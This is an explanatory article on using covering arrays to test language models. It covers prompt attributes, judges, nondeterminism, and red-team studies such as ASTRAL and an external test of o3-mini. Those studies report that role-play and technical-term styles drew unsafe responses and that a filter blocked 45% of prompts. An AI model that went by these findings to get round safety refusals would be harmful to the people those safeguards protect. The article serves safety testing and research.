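# Combinatorial Interaction Testing of Language Models Across Prompt Attributes

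## What combinatorial testing is and why it is applied to prompts

Combinatorial interaction testing is a method for choosing software tests. A tester lists the features of an input that can vary, gives each feature a short list of settings, and runs a small set of tests in which every pair of settings occurs together at least once. If pairs are not enough, the same method works for triples and larger groups. Engineers have used it for decades on compilers, telephone systems and spacecraft software. More recently they have applied it to language models, as Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*.

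Combinatorial testing suits prompts because they have features that vary. *ASTRAL* (2025), a tool that generates unsafe requests to test how chatbots respond, describes each request by its safety category, writing style and persuasion technique. It draws on combinatorial testing to choose which combinations to use.

Testing such features one at a time can miss failures that appear only when they are combined. Suppose a company checks that its chatbot answers well in English, Spanish and Swahili, and that it can reply in JSON, a text format that other programs can read, when asked in English. Even if every test passes, the company doesn't know whether the chatbot can reply in JSON when asked in Swahili. Models have missed formatting rules outside English. In *Marco-Bench-MIF* (2025), two models that are now old, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5, failed to put a rewritten Spanish text in quotation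 marks as instructed, but that example has no English control, so the language may not have been the cause. *M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested changes both separately and in combination, on models that answer questions about pictures. Of the questions that two Qwen models got right under all 40 single changes to the picture or the wording, they got 26–29% wrong under at least one combination of a picture change and a wording change.

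Testing every combination would be conclusive, but the number of combinations multiplies with each new feature. Four features with three settings each give 81 combinations. Ten features with five settings each give almost ten million, and someone has to write, run and grade a prompt for each.

### Attributes, rows and covering arrays

In this field, an *attribute* is a property of a prompt that the tester varies, such as language, and a *value* is one setting of it, such as Swahili. Software testers call an attribute a "factor" or "parameter" and a value a "level". A *row* specifies one test by giving one value for every attribute. A person or program then has to write a prompt that fits the row.

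A *t-way combination* is a choice of one value for each of *t* attributes. Swahili and JSON form a 2-way combination, or pair, and adding houseplants makes a 3-way combination, or triple.

A *covering array* of *strength t* is a set of rows in which every t-way combination appears at least once. Qin and colleagues' definition counts only allowed combinations, so no row may contain two values that cannot sensibly occur together. The attributes may also have different numbers of values.

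Combinatorial testing takes few tests because each one covers many combinations. With *k* attributes of *v* values each, there are C(k,t) × vᵗ combinations of *t* values to cover, where C(k,t) is the number of ways to pick *t* attributes out of *k*. Each test covers C(k,t) of them. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of 34 on-off switches. They have about 17 billion joint settings, but 33 tests are enough to include every setting of every three switches.

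### A nine-row example

Take four attributes with three values each:

- topic: bread baking, train travel, houseplants
- persona (who the user claims to be): student, nurse, retiree
- language: English, Spanish, Swahili
- format of the answer: paragraph, bulleted list, JSON

Four attributes with three values each give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible rows. The attributes can be paired in six ways, and each pairing has nine combinations of values, which makes 54 pairs of values. The following nine rows contain all 54 pairs.

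| Row | Topic | Persona | Language | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bread baking | Student | English | Paragraph |
| 2 | Bread baking | Nurse | Spanish | JSON |
| 3 | Bread baking | Retiree | Swahili | Bulleted list |
| 4 | Train travel | Student | Spanish | Bulleted list |
| 5 | Train travel | Nurse | Swahili | Paragraph |
| 6 | Train travel | Retiree | English | JSON |
| 7 | Houseplants | Student | Swahili | JSON |
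| 8 | Houseplants | Nurse | English | Bulleted list |
| 9 | Houseplants | Retiree | Spanish | Paragraph |

Any pair of columns can be checked by ignoring the other two. In the language and format columns, English occurs with a paragraph in row 1, JSON in row 6 and a list in row 8. Spanish occurs with JSON in row 2, a list in row 4 and a paragraph in row 9. Swahili occurs with a list in row 3, a paragraph in row 5 and JSON in row 7. These are all nine combinations of language and format, and each of the other five pairs of columns also contains all nine of its combinations.

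No smaller array could cover every pair, since language and format alone have nine pairs and each row holds only one of them. Nine rows with six pairs each make exactly 54, so every pair appears only once, which makes the table an *orthogonal array*. A covering array in general has to include each combination at least once. This looser requirement leads to some repetition, but Kuhn, Kacker and Lei point out that it lets testers compute arrays for much larger problems.

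A more obvious way to use nine tests is to run row 1 and then vary it one attribute at a time, trying the two other values of topic, persona, language and format. These tests include every value but only 30 of the 54 pairs. The missing pairs, such as Swahili with JSON, all join two values that differ from those in row 1.

The array's nine rows cover every pair of values but only 36 of the 108 triples. If the chatbot failed only when somebody asked about train travel, in Swahili, for an answer in JSON, all nine tests would pass. Covering every triple requires an array of strength 3, which here needs at least 27 rows.

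### How many conditions does a software fault need?

The reason for testing only pairs or triples of settings is empirical rather than mathematical, and it rests largely on a few studies that NIST researchers began in 1999. They read records of real faults and counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each one. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) give the example of a microwave oven that fails when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes. That fault has two conditions, so tests that cover all pairs of settings would find it.

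The earliest data came from medical devices. Wallace and Kuhn, in *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, studied devices that manufacturers recalled between 1983 and 1997 because of software problems. They identified the type of fault in 342 recalls, but only 109 of those records had enough detail to count conditions. Kuhn and Reilly (2002), in *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, then examined 194 bug reports for the Mozilla web browser and 171 for the Apache web server. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo added 329 error reports from a NASA system, still in development, for storing and analysing scientific data.

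The NIST guide lists these results with two other sets, one from network security software and one from TCAS, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Researchers planted the TCAS faults. Each figure below is the percentage of a system's recorded failures that took at most the given number of conditions to trigger.

| System | 1 condition | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
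| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | | |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | | |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | |
| TCAS | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | |

NIST researchers call the pattern the *interaction rule*. Most failures require one or two conditions, progressively fewer require three, four or more, and none in these six sets required more than six. The guide reports that denial-of-service vulnerabilities, which let an attacker knock a system offline, required even fewer conditions. Of 3,045 such vulnerabilities, 93% required a single condition and none required more than three.

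If no fault in a program needs more than *t* conditions, and the tester's values include those that cause the faults, then a covering array of strength *t* will expose every fault, just as testing all combinations would. Each column of figures can therefore be read as the share of known faults that an array of that strength would have exposed. Pairs do well for the medical devices but miss almost half the faults in TCAS. Triples expose at least 87% everywhere except TCAS. So "low strength" in this literature covers more than pairs. NIST's web page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering all 4-way to 6-way combinations where a tester wants very strong assurance, but says that even this does not guarantee finding every defect.

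Kuhn, Kacker and Lei suggest that the curve flattens so early because programs contain few branching points that depend on many variables at once. They examined 7,685 "if" and "while" conditions in the software of five airborne systems. About 74% of the conditions involved one variable, 94% one or two, and 98% no more than three. The match with the fault data is loose, since in most of the systems the failures needed more conditions than the branch data would predict. Still, branching provides a mechanism for the rule, because a fault inside two nested "if" statements appears only when both conditions are true.

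Kuhn and Reilly acknowledge weaknesses in the records. A bug database holds only the bugs that people found, and people may find the easy ones first, so the true curve could flatten later than the recorded one. Server bug reports could have the opposite effect, making the recorded curve flatten too late, because they often listed a whole set of configuration settings when perhaps one or two had caused the failure. In the 2004 comparison, failures in medical devices already on the market were easier to trigger than those in software still in development, although one might expect simple faults to disappear as a product matures.

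### Deciding what counts as a failure

Many of those bug reports described failures anyone could recognise, such as a window that stayed blank. With a language model, it is often unclear whether a response is a failure. Software testers call a version of this difficulty the *oracle problem*. Generating many test inputs is of little use if testers cannot tell what the correct outputs would be.

For language models, the usual solution is a *judge*, meaning whatever decides if a response counts as a failure. For the JSON rows above, a few lines of code that try to parse the answer can check the format but not the quality of the houseplant advice. In safety testing, the judge is normally a person, a classifier or another language model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the judge as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns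 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it did not. The *attack success rate* is the average of these values, which is the share of adversarial prompts whose responses the judge marks as unsafe.

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from the standard it stands in for. A tester wants to know whether a response breaks, say, a company's policy as an expert would read it. The judge is a cheaper and often poor substitute for that expert, and its mistakes carry over into the attack success rate. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) gives a measure of how much this can matter. Two language models judging with the same instructions sorted responses to harmful requests into refusals, partial answers and full answers. They agreed 89% of the time, but most responses were refusals, which made agreement by chance more likely. Agreement beyond chance was more modest, with a Cohen's kappa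 of 0.62, where 1 is perfect.

If two of the nine rows in a covering array fail, the attack success rate is 22%, but this does not mean that 22% of real requests would fail. The array gives rare and common combinations similar weight because its purpose is to cover all of them. Estimating the rate in actual use would require prompts in the proportions in which users, or attackers, send them.

### Where a language model may break the assumptions

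The argument for low strengths rests on the assumption that a combination that triggers a fault does so every time. Language models usually pick each word, or piece of a word, at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can get different answers. Larsen tested 876 harmful requests on four fairly small models, of 7 to 12 billion parameters, under 20 settings that varied the random seed and the *temperature*, which controls how random the choice is. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received different verdicts under different settings.

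Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable option, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In Larsen's runs, 5–12% of requests still changed verdict at temperature zero, partly because the judge's own verdicts varied. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation in the models to the way servers group requests. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the service. Batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes which word is most probable. According to *GYROval* (2026), the lab got 80 different completions from 1,000 runs at temperature zero, and 1,000 identical ones after it rewrote the calculations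 so that batch size no longer mattered. People who run a model on their own machines can make that change, but those who test a commercial service over the internet generally can't.

When a pair fails only some of the time, a covering array still guarantees that the pair is tried, but not that the failure is detected. Suppose Swahili with JSON fails one time in five. Only row 7 contains that pair, so a single run of it will miss the failure four times out of five. With ten runs, the chance of missing it drops to about 11%. Repeating the runs makes detection more likely, but it offsets the reduction in runs that made the array attractive.

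A second assumption is that there are separate faults to find. In ordinary software, a fault is a wrong line of code that someone can correct. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, and an attribute may only slightly change the probability of failure. For example, the chatbot might fail on 2% of English requests for a paragraph, 5% of Swahili requests for a paragraph, 4% of English requests for JSON and 7% of Swahili requests for JSON. Swahili adds three percentage points, JSON adds two, and together they add five. Some Swahili JSON tests will fail, but no fault is specific to the pair. The explanation from branching points does not apply either, because no line in the model reads "if Swahili and JSON". Language models could still turn out to follow something like the interaction rule, but the evidence would have to come from language models rather than from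 bug reports about Mozilla and Apache.

The assumption that an input is a list of parameter values seems the hardest to defend. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo claim that low-strength tests can stand in for exhaustive ones if each variable has a small set of discrete values and the software's behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. For continuous quantities such as temperature or speed, they suggest dividing the range into classes and assuming that any member of a class can represent the rest.

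Prompts meet neither condition well. The combination "houseplants, student, Swahili, JSON" describes a class of texts with no obvious limit. One might be a single blunt sentence, and another a rambling message that asks for JSON at the end. The array has no column for where an instruction appears, so if the chatbot fails to follow instructions that come late, whether row 7 passes depends on how somebody happened to write the prompt. A long conversation, in which each reply depends on what came before, closely resembles the sequences of events that the 2004 paper set aside.

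Even with the texts fixed, the guarantee depends on how the tester divides them into attributes. Wan and Wang's image tests, for example, used five ways of degrading a picture and five ways of garbling a question, each at four levels of severity. If the tester treats the altered picture as one attribute with 20 values and the altered question as another, covering all pairs means running all 400 combinations. Treating the kind and severity of each alteration as separate attributes gives four attributes, and 25 rows are enough to cover every pair. Both sets of tests are "pairwise", but suppose a model fails only when a slight blur is combined with a moderate dose of one kind of typing error. The first set is certain to include that case. In the second, it is a 4-way combination that the 25 rows may well leave out.

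## Choosing the attributes, values and constraints

Before testers can build a covering array, they have to choose its columns and the values that may appear in each. These choices make up the *input model*. The array cannot compensate for an attribute missing from the model or a value that has two meanings. Borazjany, Ghandehari and colleagues argue in *An Input Space Modeling Methodology for Combinatorial Testing* that the effectiveness of combinatorial testing depends largely on the quality of this model. They recommend working out the structure of the input before listing any values. For a chatbot, testers could separate the operator's standing instructions, the user's message and any attached document, and then choose attributes for each.

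### A formal definition

Qin and colleagues define an input model as a triple (P, V, R):

- P = {p₁, …, pₖ} is the set of attributes.
- V = {V₁, …, Vₖ} gives each attribute pᵢ a finite set of values Vᵢ.
- R is the set of constraints, each of which is a condition on values that occur together.

There are |V₁| × … × |Vₖ| possible rows. A row is valid if it satisfies every constraint in R, and a t-way combination is allowed if at least one valid row contains it. In Qin and colleagues' example, a program runs on three operating systems, three browsers, two kinds of network and two databases, which makes 36 possible rows. One constraint rules out Linux with Internet Explorer on a local network, which removes two rows, one for each database. Nine of the remaining 34 rows are enough to cover every allowed pair.

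### Finding attributes and dividing them into values

A chatbot often has only one input, a piece of text, but testers can combine different properties of that text. NIST's *DOs and DON'Ts of testing* (2016) gives the example of a program that searches a file for a string. The string is a single input, but a tester can vary its length, whether it contains spaces or quotation marks, and whether it occurs in the file. Testers can vary a prompt's language and persona in the same way. NIST advises taking attributes from written requirements rather than only from examples of use, because testers who think up examples tend to overlook values. For a chatbot, the requirements might be a content policy, a list of supported languages and the formats that other programs expect.

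A tester can simply list the supported languages, but has to divide ranges such as a user's age or the length of a prompt into classes. Kuhn and colleagues recommend taking the borders between classes from the specification. Their example is a program that lets employees in between 9 am and 5 pm. Programmers often make mistakes at borders, so Kuhn and colleagues test each border, the minute before it and the minute after it, along with the start and end of the day, for a total of eight values. If a chatbot's policy forbids gambling tips for anyone under 18, a tester using the same method would include users who say they are 17 and 18, because values such as "young", "middle-aged" and "old" could miss the border.

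No specification defines the boundaries between values of a vague property such as politeness. The tester can replace it with features that a reader can recognise, such as whether the prompt says "please", insults the chatbot or does neither. To check the values, the tester can see whether two people assign the same ones to the same prompts. "Misspellings", one of the writing styles in *ASTRAL*, would probably pass this check. "Logical appeal" might not, because the tool defines it as using logical and reasonable sentences, which describes most well-written prompts.

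Each extra value can add rows to the array. A pairwise array has at least as many rows as the product of the two largest value counts, and an array of strength 3 has at least as many as the product of the three largest. NIST therefore suggests four to six values for most attributes and no more than ten or twelve.

### ASTRAL's three attributes

*ASTRAL* takes its safety categories from BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful questions, and its styles and persuasion techniques from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of whether models refuse such questions.

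| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Safety category (14) | Animal abuse; child abuse; controversial topics and politics; discrimination; drugs and weapons; financial and property crime; hate speech; misinformation; non-violent unethical behaviour; privacy violation; self-harm; sexual content; terrorism and organised crime; violence |
| Writing style (6) | Slang; uncommon dialects; technical terms; role play; misspellings; questions |
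| Persuasion technique (5) | Evidence; expert endorsement; misrepresentation; authority endorsement; logical appeal |

Crossing the three attributes gives 14 × 6 × 5 = 420 combinations, which the developers call a coverage matrix. They point out that adding attributes, such as language, would multiply this number, and propose pairwise or three-way selection to keep it down. With three attributes, 84 combinations would cover every pair of values, while three-way coverage would require all 420. Adding five languages as a fourth attribute would raise the total to 2,100, but 84 combinations could still cover every pair and 420 every triple.

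The developers tested the full matrix rather than a reduced array, using three prompts for each combination (1,260 in all), so the results cannot show how many of the failures a covering array would have found. GPT-3.5 wrote the prompts and served as the judge. The developers produced three versions of the prompt set. For the first, they gave GPT-3.5 examples of harmful prompts for each category. For the second, they added examples of the styles and persuasion techniques, and for the third, they added a web search for recent news.

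For comparison, the developers drew 1,260 prompts at random from BeaverTails, 90 for each category, and ran these and ASTRAL's prompts on seven models that are now old. On five of them, at least two versions of ASTRAL produced more than twice as many unsafe responses as the BeaverTails sample. On the other two, Llama 3 and Vicuna, the best version produced 22% and 31% more. One version produced fewer unsafe responses than BeaverTails on Llama 3, 56 against 59.

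Coverage of combinations may have had little to do with this advantage. ASTRAL's generator started from example prompts for each category that had already drawn unsafe responses from GPT-3.5, whereas the BeaverTails sample was random. To isolate the effect of coverage, an experiment would have to change only how the generator selects combinations.

Role play was the most effective style on four of the seven models in the second version and on five in the third. Technical terms also did well, but neither style worked well on the two Llama models. Prompts about drugs and weapons, financial crime, misinformation and terrorism produced many failures, while those about child abuse and discrimination produced few, though the ranking depended on the model.

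Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues later ran the 1,260 prompts from the third version on the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and confirmed 151 unsafe responses by hand (*o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Technical terms and role play again stood out. A third of the prompts used slang or dialect, but these accounted for only 8% of the unsafe responses. Financial crime was the worst category.

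These differences are a reason to be careful about shortening the list of categories. Fourteen values are more than NIST recommends, and merging them into six would lower the minimum size of a pairwise array from 84 rows to 36. But if a merged category contained both financial crime and child abuse, a row could test only one of them, even though results for the two seem to differ considerably.

### Why attributes need a neutral value

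In both studies, the choice of persuasion technique made little difference. Every prompt used one of the five techniques, so the data cannot show whether persuasion itself affects safety. All five might make unsafe responses more likely by the same amount, or none of them might. Distinguishing these possibilities would require prompts with no persuasion.

A *neutral value*, such as "no persuasion" or "no persona", provides that comparison. It is also needed to identify combination failures, which disappear when any one of the values involved is removed. Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer to a role-play prompt that cites an expert. To find out whether the failure requires both the role play and the citation, the tester has to try each without the other. ASTRAL's attributes don't allow either test. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) could look for failures that required both a picture change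 and a wording change because its severity scale included a level zero, which left the picture or the question unchanged.

Some attributes have no natural "none" value. Every prompt is in some language, so the tester has to pick a baseline, such as the language in which the model has been tested most. For a safety category, the baseline can be a harmless request of similar length and form. The tester can then check whether an attribute value such as slang also makes answers to harmless requests worse.

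Neutral values add relatively few rows to a covering array. Adding a plain style and "no persuasion" to ASTRAL's lists would increase the full matrix from 420 combinations to 588, but a pairwise array only from 84 rows to 98. Each category would appear with each style only once in those 98 rows, with whatever persuasion technique the array assigned, so some comparisons that a tester might want would be missing. The tester would still have to add some controls after seeing which rows fail.

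### Overlapping values and missing attributes

The values of an attribute should be mutually exclusive, because a row can hold only one of them. ASTRAL's styles overlap, since a prompt can use slang, contain misspellings and ask a question at once, and the paper's sample of slang is a question. If "slang" rows and "question" rows both contain questions, comparing their failure rates does not isolate the effect of asking a question. Because style is a single attribute, there is also no row that specifies both slang and misspellings.

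Separate attributes solve both problems. They could be register (plain, slang, dialect, technical), spelling (correct, misspelled), sentence form (question, command, statement) and whether the prompt gives the model a role (no, yes). Together they allow 48 styles instead of six. With 14 categories and six persuasion values, including "none", the full matrix would grow to 4,032 combinations, but 84 rows could still cover every pair.

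Role play also overlaps with the persona attribute, if the tester adds one. ASTRAL's role-play style has the model act as somebody, such as a doctor or a company insider, while a persona describes who the user claims to be. If a row contains only "role play, nurse", one writer may tell the model to act as a nurse and another may write as a nurse. If "persona" covers both meanings, "role play, no persona" is a contradiction. It is clearer to use one attribute for the model's role and another for the user's claimed identity, and to remove role play from the styles.

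Missing attributes are harder to notice. A prompt set can cover the value "drugs" hundreds of times but hardly mention a particular drug. *ASTRAL* gives the example of fentanyl, the leading cause of drug deaths, which appears only once among 839 drug-related entries in BeaverTails.

ASTRAL's matrix may have had a gap of this kind. The third version searched recent news, but no attribute recorded which events the prompts mentioned. The same researchers used it twice on a test version of OpenAI's o3-mini. With prompts from November 2024, they confirmed two unsafe responses among the 90 prompts on controversial topics and politics (2%). With new prompts from January 2025, they confirmed 29 among 450 (6%). They link the later failures to prompts about Donald Trump's pardons for the January 6 rioters. Two failures are too few for a firm comparison, but the two sets of prompts nominally had the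 same categories, styles and persuasion techniques. If the news made the difference, the input model was missing an attribute for it.

If several prompts written for the same row get different verdicts, an attribute may be missing. Random variation in the model's answers can also cause this, so the tester should first run each prompt a few times. If one prompt consistently fails and another consistently passes, they differ in a way that affects the verdict but that the row does not specify.

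### Ruling out combinations

*A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes *hard* constraints, which exclude combinations that would stop the test from running, from *soft* constraints, which exclude combinations that the tester considers not worth running. A language model accepts any text, so the hard constraints on prompts come mostly from how the values are defined. For example, a conversation with only one message cannot have the harmful request in its third message.

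Testers usually write a constraint as a forbidden combination or as a rule of the form "if A, then B". Sometimes one value makes a whole attribute meaningless. If a conversation has only one message, for example, the attribute "which message contains the request" does not apply. Wu and colleagues explain that the tester can give that attribute an extra "void" value, and add rules that require it in one-message conversations and forbid it in all others. A void value differs from a neutral value such as "no persona", which is a real setting that should occur with every language and format.

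Constraints are safer than deleting invalid rows from a finished array, because a deleted row may contain the only test of a valid combination. Kuhn and colleagues describe ten test configurations, two of which put Internet Explorer on an operating system that does not support it. Deleting those two would also remove the only test of Linux with the IPv6 network protocol. Given the constraint, the program that generates the array returned nine valid configurations, including one that tested Linux with IPv6.

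Constraints can increase the number of tests. In the earlier nine-row example with bread baking and houseplants, every pair appears exactly once. If the tester forbids Swahili with JSON, row 7 becomes invalid, and the tester must cover its five other pairs in other rows. Wu and colleagues note that forbidding a combination in such an orthogonal array always increases the number of rows required. Here the tester would need at least ten rows to cover the remaining 53 pairs, one more than it took to cover all 54.

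Constraints can also combine to exclude more than the tester intended. Wu and colleagues give the example of a word processor in which text cannot be both superscript and subscript. If the tester adds a rule that bold text must be superscript, bold subscript becomes impossible, although neither rule mentions it. When there are only a few prompt attributes, a tester can check for such side effects by listing the pairs of values that appear in no valid row.

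Too few constraints allow contradictory rows. Ordinary software may reject such a test, but a language model asked to write a prompt for a contradictory row will probably ignore one of the values and write something anyway. The tester then records a pair as covered even though no prompt contains it. Too many constraints remove combinations that could have revealed failures. This is a particular risk in safety testing, where attackers may deliberately use combinations that look unnatural. ASTRAL excluded none of its 420 combinations, and one of its published prompts recites election polling figures in heavy slang. Few people would write that way, but the prompt is still a usable test. It seems best to forbid only combinations that contradict themselves.

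### How splitting an attribute changes the guarantee

Wan and Wang write that "the factorization determines the guarantee". They use five types and four strengths of picture change, and the same numbers for wording change. Pairwise coverage takes 400 rows if type and strength share a column, or 25 if they have separate columns. The following table adds arrays of higher strength and shows how many exact combinations of a picture change and a wording change the smallest array in each case would include.

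| Input model | Strength of the array | Fewest rows | Exact combinations included, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two attributes with 20 values each | 2 | 400 | 400 |
| Four attributes with 5, 4, 5 and 4 values | 2 | 25 | 25 |
| Four attributes with 5, 4, 5 and 4 values | 3 | 100 | 100 |
| Four attributes with 5, 4, 5 and 4 values | 4 | 400 | 400 |

The 25-row array is a good choice if failures depend on type alone. Suppose blurring the picture and adding typing errors to the question always causes a failure, however slight the changes are. One row combines the two, so the array is certain to expose the failure. If the blur has to be strong, the failure depends on three values, and the array includes only a quarter of such triples. If the typing errors must also have one particular strength, the chance that a 25-row array includes the right combination falls to one in sixteen.

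The same choice comes up with personas. A tester could write 20 complete personas, such as "retired nurse", or combine five occupations with four age groups. A pairwise array that uses complete personas is certain to include a retired nurse who asks for JSON. If occupation and age group are separate attributes, the array is certain to include a nurse who asks for JSON and a retired person who asks for JSON, but they may be different people.

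Conversely, testers can merge attributes, which Wu and colleagues describe as one of the oldest ways to deal with constraints. If two attributes have two values each and one of the four combinations is forbidden, testers can replace them with a single attribute whose values are the three allowed combinations, which removes the need for a constraint. Merging also strengthens the coverage guarantee, since a pair that includes a merged value covers three of the original attributes. However, the merged attribute has a longer list of values and usually requires more rows, so merging makes most sense for attributes that the tester expects to act together.

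### When one value hides the others

Running a row does not always test the combinations in it. Suppose the tester adds bomb-making to the chatbot's list of topics, and the chatbot refuses to discuss it in any language or format. A row that combines bomb-making, Swahili and JSON then passes because refusing is the right response, but the tester does not learn whether the chatbot can write JSON in Swahili.

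A crash early in a test can prevent the program from reaching behaviour that would normally come later, as Sabancı University's *Combinatorial Interaction Testing* explains. Software testers call this *masking*. The tester cannot count the later behaviour as tested until another test covers the same combinations, or until someone fixes the error and repeats the test. *Feedback driven adaptive combinatorial testing* (Dumlu, 2011) conjectures that masking leaves many combinations untested in practice, and proposes an adaptive method that uses feedback from earlier tests.

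*Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the model in January 2025, before its release, that again ran the full matrix. The researchers used 10,080 prompts, or 24 for each combination, of which 3,780 came from the three original versions and 6,300 were new. GPT-3.5 marked 122 responses as unsafe and left 29 undecided. The researchers read these 151 responses and confirmed that 87 were unsafe, including 33 on controversial topics and politics, 14 on animal abuse and 13 on terrorism or organised crime. They did not check the responses that GPT-3.5 had marked as safe.

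However, 4,491 of the prompts, or 45%, produced a "policy violation" error. The researchers believe a filter blocked these prompts before they reached the model, and counted them as safe. This is reasonable for the system as a whole, because a user would not have received a harmful answer, but it provides no evidence about the model itself. Of the 5,589 prompts that did not trigger the error, 1.6% led to confirmed unsafe responses, compared with 0.9% of all prompts. Without the filter, the rate might be even higher, since the filter probably blocked the most blatant requests. Arrieta and colleagues recommended that OpenAI rerun the blocked prompts if it released the model without the filter.

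The self-harm results show how masking can mislead. None of the 720 self-harm prompts led to a confirmed unsafe response, but this may be largely due to the filter, since the researchers mention self-harm as one of the subjects that OpenAI's usage policy covers.

This test used 24 prompts for each combination, so a few could get through even if the filter stopped the rest. A covering array with one prompt per row lacks this protection. In an 84-row pairwise array for ASTRAL's attributes, each pair of category and style appears in only one row, so if a filter stopped 45% of the rows, about 37 of the 84 pairs would go untested.

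A value that always causes a failure can hide the effects of other values in the same way. If role play made a model answer every harmful request, all the role-play rows would fail, and the tester could not tell from those rows whether misspellings or an expert's endorsement made any difference.

A few preliminary prompts can reveal both problems. The tester tries each value with every other attribute at its neutral setting to find which values always lead to a refusal or a failure. Those values can go into a separate set of tests, so that the remaining combinations are tested in rows where the model's behaviour can vary. When the categories are harmful, the tester can use harmless requests to test combinations of the other attributes. If ASTRAL had a plain style and a "no persuasion" value, 42 harmless prompts would be enough to try every style with every persuasion technique. If a filter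 still blocks a row, the tester should record that row's combinations as untested and place them in new rows.

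## Choosing the strength and building the array

Once the input model is ready, the tester chooses a strength and uses a program to build the array. Suppose a company has chosen five attributes for testing its chatbot against harmful requests.

| Attribute | Number of values | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk category | 10 | Financial crime, self-harm |
| Attack style | 10 | Plain, misspelled, spelled in Latin letters instead of the language's own script |
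| Language | 8 | English, Spanish, Swahili |
| Persona | 6 | None, nurse, student |
| Format | 4 | Paragraph, bulleted list, JSON |

This grid has 10 × 10 × 8 × 6 × 4 = 19,200 possible rows.

### The fewest rows at each strength

The five attributes form ten pairs. Category and style have 10 × 10 = 100 combinations of values, category and language have 80, and all ten pairs together have 564. The totals for larger groups of attributes, counted the same way, are as follows.

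| Strength | Combinations to cover | Combinations in each row | Fewest possible rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 564 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 4,072 | 10 | 800 |
| 4 | 14,240 | 5 | 4,800 |
| 5 | 19,200 | 1 | 19,200 |

The last column gives the minimum number of rows. It is the product of the largest value counts, such as 10 × 10 × 8 for triples, because each row holds only one combination of values for those attributes. Qin and colleagues state the same minimum.

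An array of the minimum size exists for pairs in this grid, though such an array does not always exist. With the categories and styles each numbered from 0 to 9, the array has one row for each combination of category *c* and style *s*. The other three values in each row come from remainders after division.

| Attribute | Remainder to calculate | How remainders correspond to values |
|---|---|---|
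| Language | *c* + *s*, divided by 10 | 0 to 7 are the eight languages; for 8 and 9, use any language |
| Persona | *c* + 2*s*, divided by 11 | The six personas are 8; 0 or 5; 1 or 6; 2 or 7; 3 or 9; 4 or 10 |
| Format | *c* + 3*s*, divided by 11 | The four formats are 0 or 1; 2 or 3; 4 to 8; 9 or 10 |

For example, category 3 with style 7 gives the remainders 0, 6 and 2, so its row uses the first language, the third persona and the second format. The 100 rows contain all 564 pairs, which a few lines of code can confirm.

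### What a pairwise array leaves out

In a 100-row array, each category-style pair appears once, so it is tested in only one language. The array therefore contains 100 of the 800 category-style-language triples. If the chatbot gives unsafe answers only for one particular combination of category, style and language, the chance that the array includes that combination is one in eight.

The array covers a larger share of triples when the attributes have fewer values. Every persona-language pair appears with at least one format, so the array contains at least 48 of the 192 persona-language-format triples. Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues give the general rule in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*. If each attribute has *v* values, an array of strength *t* covers at least 1/*v* of the combinations at strength *t* + 1. By the same reasoning, applied to each group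 of three attributes in the grid, a 100-row array contains between 788 and 1,000 of the 4,072 triples, or 19–25%.

Kuhn and colleagues suggest that further testing may not be worthwhile if existing tests cover more than 75% of the combinations at the next strength. The pairwise array is far below that threshold, and an 800-row array of strength 3 would be too, since it would cover at most 4,000 of the 14,240 four-way combinations (28%).

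### How the size grows

Adding attributes requires few extra rows. Nine rows cover all pairs of four attributes with three values each, as in the bread-baking example. Kuhn and colleagues report that a program can compute a pairwise array with fewer than 27 rows for any number of such attributes below 60, and they give a 39-row array for 360 attributes.

A standard upper bound shows why. Let *k* be the number of attributes, *v* the number of values of each, *t* the strength and *N* the number of rows in the smallest covering array. Then, with ln for the natural logarithm and C(k,t) for the number of ways to pick *t* attributes out of *k*, and rounding up to a whole row:

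N ≤ [ln C(k,t) + t ln v] / ln[vᵗ / (vᵗ − 1)]

Sarkar and Colbourn (2016), in *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays*, prove this by filling an array at random:

1. A random row contains a given t-way combination with probability 1/vᵗ, so *N* random rows all miss it with probability (1 − 1/vᵗ)ᴺ.
2. There are C(k,t) × vᵗ combinations, so the expected number missing is C(k,t) × vᵗ × (1 − 1/vᵗ)ᴺ.
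3. If this expected number is below 1, at least one array must have no combinations missing, because the number missing is always a whole number. Solving for *N* gives the bound.

The number of attributes affects the bound only through ln C(k,t), which grows roughly as *t* ln *k*. The number of values matters much more, because dividing by ln[vᵗ / (vᵗ − 1)] is nearly the same as multiplying by vᵗ. For pairwise coverage of five attributes with ten values each, the bound is about 690 rows. Doubling the number of attributes raises it to about 840, while doubling the number of values raises it to about 3,300.

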